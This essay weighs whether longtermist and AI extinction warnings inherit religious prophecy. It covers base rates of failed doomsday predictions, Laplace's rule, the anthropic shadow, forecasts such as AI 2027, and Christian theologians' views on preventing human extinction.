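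So religious ancestry matters most when people accept an idea because it feels right, or because everyone around them accepts it, and can't check it in any other way. The main longtermist ideas differ a good deal in how far people can check them.

| Idea | Suggested religious ancestor | Main support today | Reason to recheck it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity could die out | None, since Christians expected it to endure | Fossils, physics, nuclear weapons | None |
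| Suffering matters equally whenever it happens | God's impartial judgement | Arguments about fairness | Slight |
| Humanity will become safe for good | Christ's thousand-year reign | Disputed theories about growth and technology | Moderate |
| Minds should fill the universe | A creator who filled the cosmos with life | Intuitions about the value of extra happy lives | Strong |
| History has a perfect final state | The kingdom of God | Very little | Very strong |

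A longtermist who rechecked the idea that extra happy lives are valuable might find the arguments for it as good as before, and keep it. Many longtermists reject the last idea in the table, including MacAskill, who warns against designing a utopia.

Critics of work on existential risk point to its ancestry in eugenics as well as religion. Harper complains that the word "eugenics" never appears in *X-Risk*, despite the eugenicists' interest in extinction. The biologist Julian Huxley, for example, warned in 1936 that humanity would "gradually destroy itself" unless it adopted eugenics. Moynihan describes the eugenic ideas of another biologist, J. B. S. Haldane, as the "daring task of redirecting our own evolution", and says that "bioenhancement" is the path to the future. Harper calls the wish to prevent extinction and provide for future people laudable, and doesn't claim that this history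 refutes anyone, but warns that people with high ideals have made terrible mistakes in this area before. That is a fair use of ancestry, because the eugenicists were far too sure that they knew which people were unfit, and someone who wants to improve the species today could easily make the same mistake.

Gebru and Torres go further and argue that the eugenic roots of the TESCREAL movements make their plans for AI dangerous. Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion, criticises this reasoning in The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026). Eugenics was ordinary science in the early twentieth century, and van Geuns thinks its influence is too widespread for it to work as "a simple taint". Statistics, for example, developed alongside it. Ronald Fisher, who asked in 1926 whether eugenics could stop civilisations from decaying, also invented methods that researchers still use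 to test new drugs, and people don't refuse medicines for that reason. Van Geuns wants to treat the label "secular religion" similarly, as "not a gotcha but a guidepost". Scholars can use it to find where people are making large promises about the future, but they still have to examine the promises.

An idea's origins don't support it any more than they discredit it. Moynihan seems to have forgotten this in his interview, when he said that the history of existential risk gives us "a novel argument" for caring about it, because it shows that the concern grew out of centuries of human learning and isn't a passing fad. This is the genetic fallacy in reverse, and the same reasoning would support alchemy, which learned people also studied for centuries.

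The argument from descent also applies to people who feel sure that humanity is safe. Torres traces much of this confidence to the Christian belief in providence. In the nineteenth century, scientists gave it a new justification when they decided that natural disasters were always local, a view they held for more than a hundred years. When researchers proposed in 1980 that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, many palaeontologists resisted the idea until geologists identified the crater in Mexico about ten years later. Some had a good reason, because the crater was an important piece of missing evidence. But anyone who dismissed the danger only because such things don't happen was relying on an assumption that nobody had properly checked.

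## Whether failed prophecies count against warnings of catastrophe

People have been predicting the end of the world for thousands of years, and every prediction whose date has passed was wrong. In 1844 tens of thousands of Americans who followed the preacher William Miller waited for Christ to return, first in the spring and then, after a recalculation, on 22 October. Some critics group warnings of existential catastrophe with these predictions and give them about as much credence. Their objection depends only on how often similar warnings have failed, not on where the warnings came from.

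### The AI messiah

Briggs (2022), in *The AI messiah*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a man who announces that God is coming to earth, perhaps in 100 or 200 years but perhaps in 20. If people haven't prepared, they will all die or worse. If they have, they will enjoy heaven on earth and may spread across the galaxy. Briggs thinks most arguments for investing heavily in AI alignment (research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) have the same form. He gives such arguments "very close to zero weight" because humanity has heard many and all have been wrong so far. Surveys of experts wouldn't move him much if the experts come from the community that gives the warning, because he considers relying on them circular.

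The argument depends on its reference class, the set of past cases used to judge how likely a new claim is to be true. When a commenter asked Briggs what reference class he was using, he said it contained claims that a godlike creature is coming, possibly soon, and will bring heaven to those who prepare and death to those who don't.

The commenter suggested three other comparisons: a physicist warning in 1942 that atomic weapons are coming, a doctor warning in January 2020 that a new disease could kill millions unless the authorities lock down a province, and a scout telling the Aztecs in 1519 that strangers have landed in giant boats. The Aztec priests had wrongly warned for years that the sun might not rise, but the strangers did destroy the empire. The commenter thought that a small group with better technology overwhelming a large society was at least as good a model for the fear of AI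 as the Second Coming.

These cases show that warnings of sudden, enormous change are sometimes right. But the commenter hand-picked them, and none involved human extinction. A physicist who predicted the bomb in 1942 and added that humanity might die out would have been right about the bomb and, so far, wrong about extinction. Another commenter noticed that there are many more historical examples of disaster than of heaven. The comparison with conquest therefore supports only the prediction of disaster, which is the part that someone who simply wants to prevent extinction needs.

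The first commenter also doubted that there have been many independent messianic claims, since most religions don't expect a hidden god to return and transform the world. The commenter wasn't sure about Islam, though many Muslims expect a redeemer, the Mahdi. If most of the failures come from a few related traditions, Briggs has less evidence than he seems to, because preachers who calculate different dates from the same book of the Bible are more or less repeating one mistake.

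A third commenter accepted that the base rate (the share of similar claims that came true) was low. People hear so many persuasive arguments for false conclusions that it is often wise not to be persuaded. But someone who always deferred to what others believe would have to give Christianity a 31.1% chance of being the true religion and Islam a 24.9% chance. The commenter trusted the warnings about AI because the people who give them reason more carefully than most millenarians, though plenty of millenarians would say the same of themselves.

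A better reply came from a commenter who changed Briggs's story. In the new version, the man can show that prayers to the approaching god work for anyone who learns the ritual, that companies have made billions from industrialised prayer, and that the prayers are getting more effective. It would be foolish to dismiss him because earlier prophets were wrong. A base rate is a reasonable place to start, but people should move away from it when they have evidence about the particular case.

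Alexander (2022) argues in *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* that if experts are supposed to spot rare exceptions but only repeat a rule that is nearly always right, an object with the rule written on it could replace them. Several such experts also seem to confirm one another when they are all relying on the same rule.

Briggs later said that he would write the post differently. He suggested that people from cultures shaped by Christianity may use messianic language to express their hopes and fears about AI. He still thought the messianic claims were very likely wrong, but said nobody should conclude from this that AI is nothing to worry about. That is a much weaker position than giving the whole argument almost no weight.

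### Secular predictions of doom

Critics can make the same argument without mentioning religion. Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) lists a century of failed predictions that technology would destroy civilisation. The British politician Stanley Baldwin said in 1932 that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In the 1950s people feared that "cobalt bombs" would make the whole planet radioactive. The zoologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that overpopulation would cause mass starvation in the 1970s.

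Landau-Taylor finds a common pattern in warnings of catastrophe. Intellectuals describe something that could destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and some of them then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two. Activists and journalists spread these descriptions without the qualifications. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument. He concludes that such stories attract a large audience, and that we should still judge each one on its technical merits.

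This is a better reference class than Briggs's because the people in it argued from science, but some of the entries aren't simple failures. Several people between the wars expected aircraft to bomb cities indiscriminately, and they were right about that. Other dangers shrank because people acted. By Palladium's own account, most wealthy countries required industry to clean up its pollution in the 1970s, and manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A successful warning can look like a false alarm afterwards. Elizabeth Clare Prophet's followers could say the same of their decrees against nuclear war, but nobody could measure the effect of those decrees the way chemists could measure what the chemicals were doing to the ozone.

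The popular version of the argument is much weaker. *The doomers were right* describes it as a list of people who feared television, coffee shops and textile machines, and notes that the AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared fears about AI to fears about coffee. None of those earlier fears was about extinction, and the fear of textile machines was correct, since power looms put many handloom weavers out of work.

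### Warnings about AI and warnings about the climate

*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, by an undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies, compares the past predictions of three groups: evangelical Christians who expect the end soon, climate scientists, and AI researchers. The student trusts climate scientists because they reason from a known cause and their predictions have come true. Of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000, ten matched the warming that followed. AI researchers have promised too much. A British report in 1973 described pronounced disappointment within the field, and a Japanese project that cost $850 million ended in 1992 "with a whimper". The student concludes that Ord was wrong to rate AI as a greater danger than climate change.

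To explain the broken promises, the student cites *Apocalyptic AI*, a 2008 article by Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion. The article compares early Jewish and Christian apocalypses with popular books about robots. The ancient writers expected God to end history and give people glorified new bodies in a new world. The modern writers expect people to move their minds into machines and live in a virtual paradise, brought about by evolution instead of God.

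But Geraci was writing about hopes, such as what he called the "fantastic paradise" imagined by the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil (quoted in Thelot, 2026, *The AI Apocalypse*). People who fear extinction don't think evolution guarantees a good ending, so his comparison fits them badly.

Another problem with the student's ranking is that the climate models predicted temperatures, and measuring warming doesn't test a prediction of human extinction. One commenter pointed out that many predictions about the speed of AI progress had also come true, and that the apocalyptic outcome hadn't happened in either field. Someone can accept all the successful climate models and still agree with Ord that climate change is unlikely to kill everyone.

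The premise that AI never lives up to its promises is also out of date. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) is right that researchers have made bold predictions since the field began, but some recent forecasts have been too cautious. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *METR Time Horizons* gives its earlier estimate that the horizon doubled every seven months. In November 2026 METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so its staff have had to build longer ones.

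Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also finds faster progress on three measures. These mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer, and progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. Critics can no longer dismiss the warnings on the ground that the technology always disappoints, although none of this evidence shows that AI will kill anyone.

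### Ball on where the story came from

Expert concern has also become more public. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that figure "not unreasonable".

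The science writer Philip Ball says in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026) that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. He says Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of super-smart men who create technology that most people can't understand, and that the technology's danger then becomes further proof of their genius. He complains that journalists reported estimates of the risk of extinction without asking where they came from, and he thinks people should challenge this framing rather than argue about the probabilities.

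Ball is right that building a chatbot doesn't make someone an expert on extinction. Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement, as Ord's one in six was. But Ball's account of where the story of AI causing extinction came from is doubtful. He mentions that Bostrom, an academic, gave the warning in *Superintelligence* in 2014. Salon (2024) reports that rationalism and effective altruism, movements with ties to the AI companies' founders and funders, first developed and promoted the story. If that is correct, the story helped to create the industry, though the industry may well have found it useful since.

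Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had already answered a similar charge. An editorial in *Nature* had said that the spectre of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) replies that people who warn of danger usually have their motives attacked, and that decision-makers should ignore these attacks unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. Here they may bear on it slightly, since a company's staff can profit from the belief that its product is immensely powerful. But Coxon left his job, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, which is not what one would expect from people trying to promote the product.

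### What a hundred failures show

Suppose that people have made a hundred predictions of human extinction and all have failed. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a rule for estimating the chance that the next one will come true. He began by treating every possible success rate, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. Each failure then makes the high rates less plausible. After n attempts and s successes, the estimated chance of success next time is

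(s + 1)/(n + 2)

After a hundred attempts with no successes, Laplace's rule gives the next attempt a 1/102 chance of success, or about 1%. That is a high probability for extinction. Price argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in every 10 million flights, and he suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit for an acceptable risk to the species. Laplace's 1% is 100,000 times higher.

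The 1% isn't an estimate of any real danger, though. The same rule gives about a 50% chance that at least one of the next hundred predictions will come true (1 − 101/201), and hardly anyone would believe that about a hundred street preachers. The problem is that the rule gives the first prophet an even chance of being right. Someone who started out as doubtful as if they had already seen 998 failures would give the first prophet a one in 1,000 chance, and a hundred actual failures would lower that only to one in 1,100. A critic who puts the risk close to zero therefore needs some reason besides the hundred failures.

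The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* shows how a good record can mislead. Shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew before *Challenger* exploded in January 1986. Laplace's rule would have put the risk on the next flight at one in 26. NASA's managers said they aimed for one in 100,000, while its engineers, according to the physicist Richard Feynman, thought it was about one in 100. Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues at the company that made the boosters worried specifically that cold would make the rubber seals fail, and the forecast for the launch was below freezing. Every earlier shuttle had taken off in warmer weather, so the 24 safe flights were little evidence of what would happen in the cold. Similarly, failed prophecies are little evidence about a machine more capable than any human being, because nobody has built one before.

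### Nobody survives to record a success

If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to record it. Anyone looking back would therefore find that every such prediction had failed, however often such predictions come true. To see how much this could matter, suppose we start with a 50% chance that one in 20 predictions of extinction comes true and a 50% chance that none does.

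| | One in 20 comes true | None comes true |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving 100 predictions | 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6% | 100% |
| Probability of the hypothesis if survival counts as evidence | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| Probability of the hypothesis if survival tells us nothing | 50% | 50% |

The middle row applies Bayes's rule: 0.5 × 0.006 ÷ (0.5 × 0.006 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.006. The last row reflects the idea that anyone alive to do the calculation was bound to find that humanity had survived, so finding this is not evidence for either hypothesis.

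Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark reasoned in the second way in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, which discusses fears that a particle collider on Long Island might destroy the planet. They argue that any observer will find that their own species has survived so far, so the Earth's long history can't by itself rule out frequent cosmic disasters. They used the ages of planets to estimate the risk instead.

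Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, tries to measure the error. He supposes that a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in a given period, and that humans have a 10% chance of surviving if it does. Among 1,100 such planets, the volcano would erupt on 550, and people would survive on 55 of those. People would also still be living on the 550 planets without an eruption. Of the 605 planets with people, only 55, or one in 11, would have an eruption in their past. The true chance, one in two, is 5.5 times higher. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, conclude that we systematically underestimate the chance of any disaster that would leave no observers.

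Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. Survivors tend to see fewer eruptions in their past than the true chance implies. But long survival is also evidence that the true chance is low, because people on planets with frequent eruptions rarely survive long enough to study their history. Thomas argues that the two effects cancel out.

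Suppose geologists find a longer record, with eruptions in two of the last 22 periods. If the true chance of an eruption in each period is one in two, the probability of that exact sequence is (1/2)²². If the chance is one in 11, as the record suggests, the probability is (1/11)² × (10/11)²⁰, which is about 5,000 times greater. The chance of having lived through the two eruptions is the same in both cases, so it doesn't affect the comparison, and the survivors should believe the estimate of one in 11.

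Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian whose planet was never in danger. She studies Earth's history and concludes that eruptions are rare. Jack, on Earth, knows everything she does. He wouldn't exist if that history had gone differently, but Thomas sees no reason why that should lead Jack to a different conclusion.

The critics' reasoning applies to some cases. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing from the fact that none has died of a heart attack, because anyone who had would not be in the group. If the researcher had instead chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all had lived to 100, their survival would be good evidence for the diet. The dispute is about which group humanity resembles. Thomas admits that one step in the argument, about how to reason from one's own existence alone, will be controversial.

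Thomas seems to have the better argument. Someone who has pulled the trigger a hundred times in Russian roulette should conclude that the gun is probably empty, even though they couldn't have lived to conclude anything else. If so, failed predictions of extinction do count as evidence, but mainly against the claim that such predictions are often right. If the table used "one in 100" instead of "one in 20", the probability of the hypothesis would fall only from 50% to 27%.

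The selection effect can't excuse failed predictions of lesser disasters, such as Ehrlich's famine, which would have left billions of people alive to confirm it. It probably doesn't matter much for AI either. The student who wrote *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* said in a comment that the effect matters most where there have been close calls, as with nuclear weapons. AI was delayed for decades because it was hard to build.

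### Telling a forecast from a prophecy

A forecaster should be able to explain how the disaster would happen, say how likely it is, and change the estimate when the evidence changes. The explanation lets other people look for a missing step. Landau-Taylor mainly complains that people who predict doom leap from "this is possible" to "this will happen soon".

A warning that gives a probability can be checked against events, which partly answers the charge that warnings of catastrophe are unfalsifiable. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance of catastrophe this year, and you think it equally likely that they are right and that there is no risk at all. After one year without a catastrophe, your confidence that they were right should fall from 50% to 9%. If they had said 2% a year, ten such years would lower it only to 45%. Cautious forecasters deserve that patience, but they can be wrong for a long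 time before anyone notices.

Changing the estimate isn't enough by itself, since Miller's followers changed theirs too. They moved the date because it had passed and they wanted to save the belief. METR shortened its doubling time because it had tested newer models on longer tasks, and the same tests could have lengthened it. According to Palladium, Eliezer Yudkowsky avoids Miller's problem by refusing to give dates. That is honest if he doesn't know them, but it leaves his readers with less to check.

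*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, is a good forecast to test because it looks so much like a prophecy. It has a year in its title and describes, month by month, how AI becomes superintelligent and automates the economy. Whether the machines then kill everyone depends on what governments do. But the scenario also offers a mechanism, in which AI systems take over AI research and so speed up their own improvement.

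*AI 2027* also gives probabilities for when advanced AI will arrive. Palladium quotes the forecasters' clarification that 2027 was their most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Their medians, the years by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving, ranged from 2028 to 2032. They first put this clarification in a footnote, then moved it to the foreword after readers took the title as a prediction. They also released a new version of their timeline model in June 2025. A hostile reviewer writes in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* that the new version addressed some of his objections but that most of them still stand.

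Nobody can say yet whether the timing forecast has failed, because 2027 hasn't begun, but some evidence will come before 2032. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will go from 27 hours to 2,000 hours, a working year, in about 22 months, around the autumn of 2028. If it stalls far short of that, the forecasters ought to move their dates back and explain why.

The forecast is weakest on extinction. The medians estimate when the technology will arrive, and the clarification gives no probability for either ending. The ending in which everybody dies describes in detail how that happens, but readers have no probability to help them judge how seriously to take it.

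## How Christian writers judge the comparison

If longtermism offered salvation in the religious sense, people who already believe in salvation would probably treat it as a rival. Some Christian writers do. Others see no conflict with their faith and think Christians should work hard to prevent human extinction. The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because the critics mostly write about the hope of escaping old age and death through technology, while the supporters write about the risk of extinction.

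None of these writers is neutral. Theologians have a professional interest in exposing false gods, and some of the friendly writers were addressing effective altruists, who would have been pleased to find Christians agreeing with them. So the arguments matter more than the number of writers on each side.

### Riedener's argument from Aquinas

In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (2021), Stefan Riedener, a philosopher at the University of Zurich, asks what Thomists, followers of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, should think about human extinction. He starts with the usual calculation that even a tiny reduction in extinction risk saves a billion lives in expectation. Riedener thinks Thomists should agree that preventing extinction is extremely important, but for reasons that don't involve adding up anyone's welfare. He applies these reasons to cases in which people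 destroy themselves and no other intelligent beings take their place.

One Christian reason to prevent human extinction comes from natural law. Aquinas believed that God governs the universe by a plan, and that we can work out part of it from the inclinations he gave us, which are to stay alive, to have and bring up children, and to know the truth about God. On this view, no particular person has to have children, but humanity as a whole has a duty to continue. If we destroyed ourselves, we would fail in that duty together and permanently, and no one would be left to do anything else God wants from us in this life.

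Aquinas thought the worst sin was pride, which he understood as reaching for powers that belong to God, such as deciding who lives and who dies. If we died out because of weapons or machines we couldn't control, we would have badly overestimated our mastery and, in effect, made that decision for everyone who might have lived after us.

Aquinas held that human beings are the only bodily creatures God made in his own image, because only they can know him. For a utilitarian, Riedener says, a world of flourishing societies differs only in degree from one where a single lizard enjoys the sun, but for Aquinas the two worlds differ in kind. In Aquinas's view, people who wiped out those societies would have destroyed the most valuable part of creation.

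Many Christians now reject some conclusions that Aquinas drew from these ideas, such as that sex is wrong when the couple know it can't produce a child. Riedener thinks they can drop such conclusions and keep the general ideas. He also admits that Christians haven't always thought humanity ought to reproduce. Saint Paul seems to have wished that everyone were celibate, and the Cathars, a medieval sect, thought that having children was evil.

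Riedener then considers two excuses for doing nothing. Aquinas allowed people to cause some harms that they foresee but don't intend, as when someone kills an attacker in self-defence. The developers of a dangerous technology could say that they don't intend to kill anyone, but neither does a driver who speeds over a pedestrian crossing to get to a meeting on time. Aquinas required people to take due care, and to accept a foreseen harm only if the good they pursue is large enough to justify it and they have no safer way of achieving it. Riedener thinks safer ways exist, since research and treaties would lower the risks while keeping most of what new technology offers.

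The other excuse is that future people are distant from us. Jesus praised the Samaritan who helped an injured man by the roadside, and Aquinas said that we should love those closest to us more. Riedener replies that this is true of charity, but that avoiding extinction is a matter of not doing a terrible wrong, and that doing something that will kill a person in a thousand years is as wrong as doing something that will kill one next month. He calls avoiding extinction a perfect duty, which people can't fulfill by being especially generous to the poor instead.

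| Question | Adding up future welfare | Riedener's Thomist duty |
|---|---|---|
| Does it matter how many people are to come? | Yes, in direct proportion | Very little |
| Does the case depend on the danger ending soon? | Heavily | No |
| Can helping the poor take priority? | Yes, if it does more good | No |
| May we kill an innocent person to lower the risk? | Yes, if it saves enough lives | Never |
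| Is a contented plateau a catastrophe? | Yes, nearly as bad as extinction | Apparently not |

Riedener doesn't discuss the plateau, whose contented people never advance beyond today's technology. But those people would raise children, could know God, and wouldn't be trying to take his powers, so a Thomist seems to have no reason to say that they had failed. Aquinas believed that humanity has a purpose, but one that people can fulfil without leaving their village. Thorstad's doubts about lasting safety don't weaken the duty either, just as a driver has to take care today even if he will probably crash next year.

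The weakest step in Riedener's argument is the move from a duty of due care to a reason to donate. Drivers owe due care because they put others at risk, but a nurse who has never worked on a weapon or an AI system isn't putting humanity at risk in this way. Riedener avoids this problem by treating humanity as a single agent and asking what we ought to do together. But he also concludes that Christians have reason to give money to reduce existential risk, even if this leaves them with considerably less for ordinary charity. That conclusion is about individuals and needs its own argument. His case is also weaker for asteroids, as he recognises, because nobody would have caused the disaster.

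### Providence and the power to destroy humanity

A Christian could accept all this and still not worry, because a loving God wouldn't let humanity die out. Riedener answers that Christians also believe God watches over the roads, yet they still check their brakes. He doesn't find much reassurance in the Bible. God promised Noah never again to destroy all life by flood, but Revelation describes nations gathering for war just before the earth and the heavens disappear.

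Peter Wygnanski, a Catholic priest in the Diocese of East Anglia who is writing a doctorate at Durham University, thinks theology has to change. In November 2022 he posted *A theologian's response to anthropogenic existential risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name Peter Wyg. The post contains his article *Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future*, written for a Catholic publication. In it he says that trust was the right attitude to the far future while no generation could do much to affect it. Since the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, people have had what he calls a *potestas annihilationis*, a power to annihilate, so he thinks trust in providence must now coexist with the knowledge that we could destroy ourselves. He points out that Jesus first told his disciples to travel without a bag or money, but told them to take both when their mission became harder.

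Wygnanski's boldest claim, which he takes from a group of Oxford theologians, is that the date of Christ's return isn't fixed and depends partly on how people behave. Christians have usually assumed that humanity will last until the moment God has chosen. But some early Christians seem to have thought that people could affect the date, since Tertullian wrote around the year 200 that Christians prayed for the end to be delayed. If the date depends on what people do, Wygnanski says, we can't assume that Christ would return just in time to save us from a catastrophe of our own making. He compares humanity to a young believer who has a calling from God and is free to waste it.

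One commenter, an atheist and former Catholic who has studied the philosopher Derek Parfit's arguments about human extinction, thought such extinction was incompatible with Christianity. The creeds say that Christ will come to judge the living and the dead, Paul writes that those "who are alive, who are left" will rise to meet him, and Jesus promises that the gates of Hades will not prevail against his church. So there must still be people, and a church, when Christ returns. The commenter added that awareness of extinction is "purely secular" and arose only after Western culture had lost its faith in God.

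Wygnanski replied that theologians already have ways of explaining how individuals can fail to live up to God's hopes for them despite providence, and that the same explanations could work for the species. The commenter thought the two cases differed in an important way because, according to scripture, some individuals will be lost, so theologians only have to explain how that can be true. But also according to scripture, Christ will return to living people, and Wygnanski's view depends on the possibility that this won't happen.

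The commenter makes the stronger case about what the texts say, but the texts support a weaker conclusion than they might seem to. The prophecy requires some people to be alive when Christ returns, but there could be very few of them. A Christian who accepts the commenter's reading can still expect a pandemic to kill billions, or a tyranny to last for thousands of years, and has strong reason to prevent both. But this Christian can't accept the specifically longtermist reason for protecting the last survivors, for example by building shelters in case a disaster would otherwise kill everyone.

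The point about secular origins is weaker. Even if only unbelievers could have discovered the danger, believers can accept it once somebody points it out, as most have accepted the age of the earth.

Another commenter, an Anglican, had no difficulty combining the two outlooks. God promised Abraham as many descendants as there are stars, which the commenter put at 300 billion trillion. The Earth couldn't hold them all, so the commenter took the promise to imply an empire spanning many galaxies, while admitting that this was speculative. The figure, 3 × 10²³, is within a factor of four of Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of the number of people to come.

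### Whether Christians should expect less danger

Even if scripture doesn't rule out extinction, it might give Christians reason to think it less likely. Ozy Brennan, the rationalist writer who defended longtermists against the TESCREAL label, argues this in *Christians and effective altruism*, a review of *All the Lives You Can Change*, a book that introduces effective altruism to Christians. (Brennan claims to be both "a weird kind of Protestant" and an atheist.) Christians think they know how history ends, and they don't expect it to end with a machine killing everyone with an engineered virus. They also believe that a new world of infinite goodness will follow this one, so extinction wouldn't destroy everything of value. Brennan therefore expects Christian longtermists to have different priorities from secular ones, and thinks they might work less on preventing extinction and more on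 stopping bad values from becoming permanent or on preserving the church, which has already lasted longer than most institutions.

The book replies, in a passage Brennan quotes, that Christians may trust that humanity will survive without knowing how, and that God may intend to save it through the people who work on the problem, just as he used Mary's obedience and Judas's treachery. Brennan finds this too convenient. If God is certain to prevent extinction, a career spent preventing it makes no difference. And if people should do such work anyway because they might be God's instrument, the same reasoning would apply to any job, so nobody would have a reason to choose the most effective one.

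Brennan is right that certainty would make the work pointless as a way of preventing extinction, but few Christians can be certain about how to read prophecy. Suppose someone is 90% sure that God won't allow extinction, and would otherwise put the risk this century at 10%. Their estimate should be 1%, which is still equivalent to 80 million deaths among people now alive. Believing in a better world to come doesn't make those deaths unimportant, just as Christians don't think murder is harmless if the victim goes to heaven.

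Brennan also suggests that Christians should expect it to be easier to give AI safe goals, because they believe that morality is a fact about the universe and not one complicated set of human preferences among many. This seems doubtful on Christian grounds. In traditional teaching, the devil is an angel far more intelligent than any human being, who knew what God wanted and rebelled anyway. A machine could likewise learn what is right without caring about it. One of Brennan's readers, apparently a Christian, said that a superintelligent AI might be the Antichrist.

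### Salvation as a gift

The writers who see a false salvation criticize transhumanism instead. *In Tech We Trust?* (2025), an article in Zygon, a journal of religion and science, compares transhumanism with Christian salvation. Transhumanists have something like a gospel, in which the limits of the human body replace sin, trust in technology replaces faith, and life as a superior being replaces heaven. But the article lists three ways the two hopes differ, and longtermism doesn't clearly match transhumanism on all three.

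Transhumanists want a much longer life in this world, whereas Christians expect to die and hope that God will raise them to a different kind of life. Longtermists share the transhumanists' concern with this world, but they needn't promise anyone an escape from death. Transhumanists are also said to care mainly about improving individuals, while Christian salvation is something people share with each other and with the dead, including those who suffered injustice and never saw it put right. Longtermists aren't individualistic in this way, since they care about the welfare of strangers, but they can't help the dead. Moynihan's hope that future art might make amends for past suffering is the exception, and is closer in this respect to Christianity than to most transhumanism.

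The deepest difference is in how salvation comes about. For Christians, salvation means sharing in God's love, which people can only accept as a gift. But people can prevent a pandemic through their own efforts, such as improving ventilation and stockpiling vaccines, and a Christian who does so isn't trying to earn a place in heaven.

The article uses "salvation" rather loosely, to mean the desirable end of any overall story about what life is for. By that standard, most people with a cause believe in salvation. One of its objections to transhumanism is also surprisingly close to longtermism. The article argues that if people lived for ever, they would have to stop having children, and would use up resources and opportunities that future generations could have enjoyed. This objection assumes that people who don't exist yet have some claim on us.

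Gene Veith, a Lutheran writer, treats longtermism and transhumanism together. In *TESCREAL*, a March 2026 blog post on Patheos, he goes through the seven movements in Torres and Gebru's acronym. He concludes that together they have a soteriology, or doctrine of salvation, because they assume that "human beings can save themselves", with experts in technology taking the place of God.

The charge of seeking salvation without God's grace is fair when applied to someone who expects to upload their mind and live forever. As a criticism of work on extinction, it confuses rescue from physical danger with religious salvation. The people of a town who build a flood wall are saving themselves, and no Lutheran would accuse them of denying God's grace. Luther himself stayed in Wittenberg when plague broke out in 1527, and wrote that people who refused medicine because they trusted God to protect them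 were tempting God. Similarly, according to a saying attributed to Muhammad, anyone holding a palm seedling when the Last Hour arrives should plant it if they can.

Ted Peters, another Lutheran and a theologian in Berkeley, California, makes a more useful criticism in *Technological Salvation?*, a series of online essays. He takes up Becker's point that global warming, inequality and the threat of nuclear war are social problems, which better technology alone won't solve. Peters thinks Becker has noticed what Christians call sin, the human tendency to spoil our own efforts. If that tendency is permanent, Christians have good reason to doubt that humanity will ever grow up in the way Ord hopes and become safe for good. People would have to keep guarding against catastrophe in every century. But Peters doesn't reject enhancement altogether. In *Christian Transhumanism and Transhumanist Christianity*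 (2024), he asks whether Christians could use such technology to enrich the soul and improve society.

*Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching), criticises transhumanism. According to The Pillar's guide to the encyclical, Leo argues that human potential is fully realised in Christ and his church. Longtermists also write about human "potential". Leo has no obvious reason to object if they only want to keep good futures open, but if they claim to know what would complete humanity, they are giving a different answer to a question he thinks Christianity has already answered.

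In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo also quotes a speech from Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*. The wizard Gandalf says that our task is to uproot the evil in the fields we know so that later people "may have clean earth to till", and that it isn't our task to master all the tides of the world. This aim is much less ambitious than planning for a billion years. But later people can till the earth only if humanity survives, so the passage gives Catholics a reason to prevent extinction that doesn't depend on believing in a glorious future.

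### Hope for the future and hope for eternity

In his forum essay, Wygnanski looks forward to a very long future with some enthusiasm. He says that Saint Peter couldn't have foreseen the basilica that stands where he died, and that thousands of years from now Christians may have music and forms of prayer we can't imagine. He acknowledges that this is a Christian version of Ord's way of thinking. But he doesn't consider such a future salvation, because he believes the decisive event in history, Christ's death and resurrection, has already happened. A longer future would give more people the chance to benefit from it.

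Wygnanski's later article, *Motivation from Joseph Ratzinger’s Eschatological Realism for Protecting Humanity’s Future* (2024), draws on the German theologian who became Pope Benedict XVI to explain what Christians should not hope for. Ratzinger thought that Catholics couldn't believe in the last things and also hope that people would perfect the world by their own efforts. He compared a perfect future society to the fruit in the Greek myth that moves away whenever Tantalus reaches for it, because the people who make sacrifices for that society never get to live in it. In Ratzinger's view, God's kingdom isn't a later period of history, so believers can begin to share in it now.

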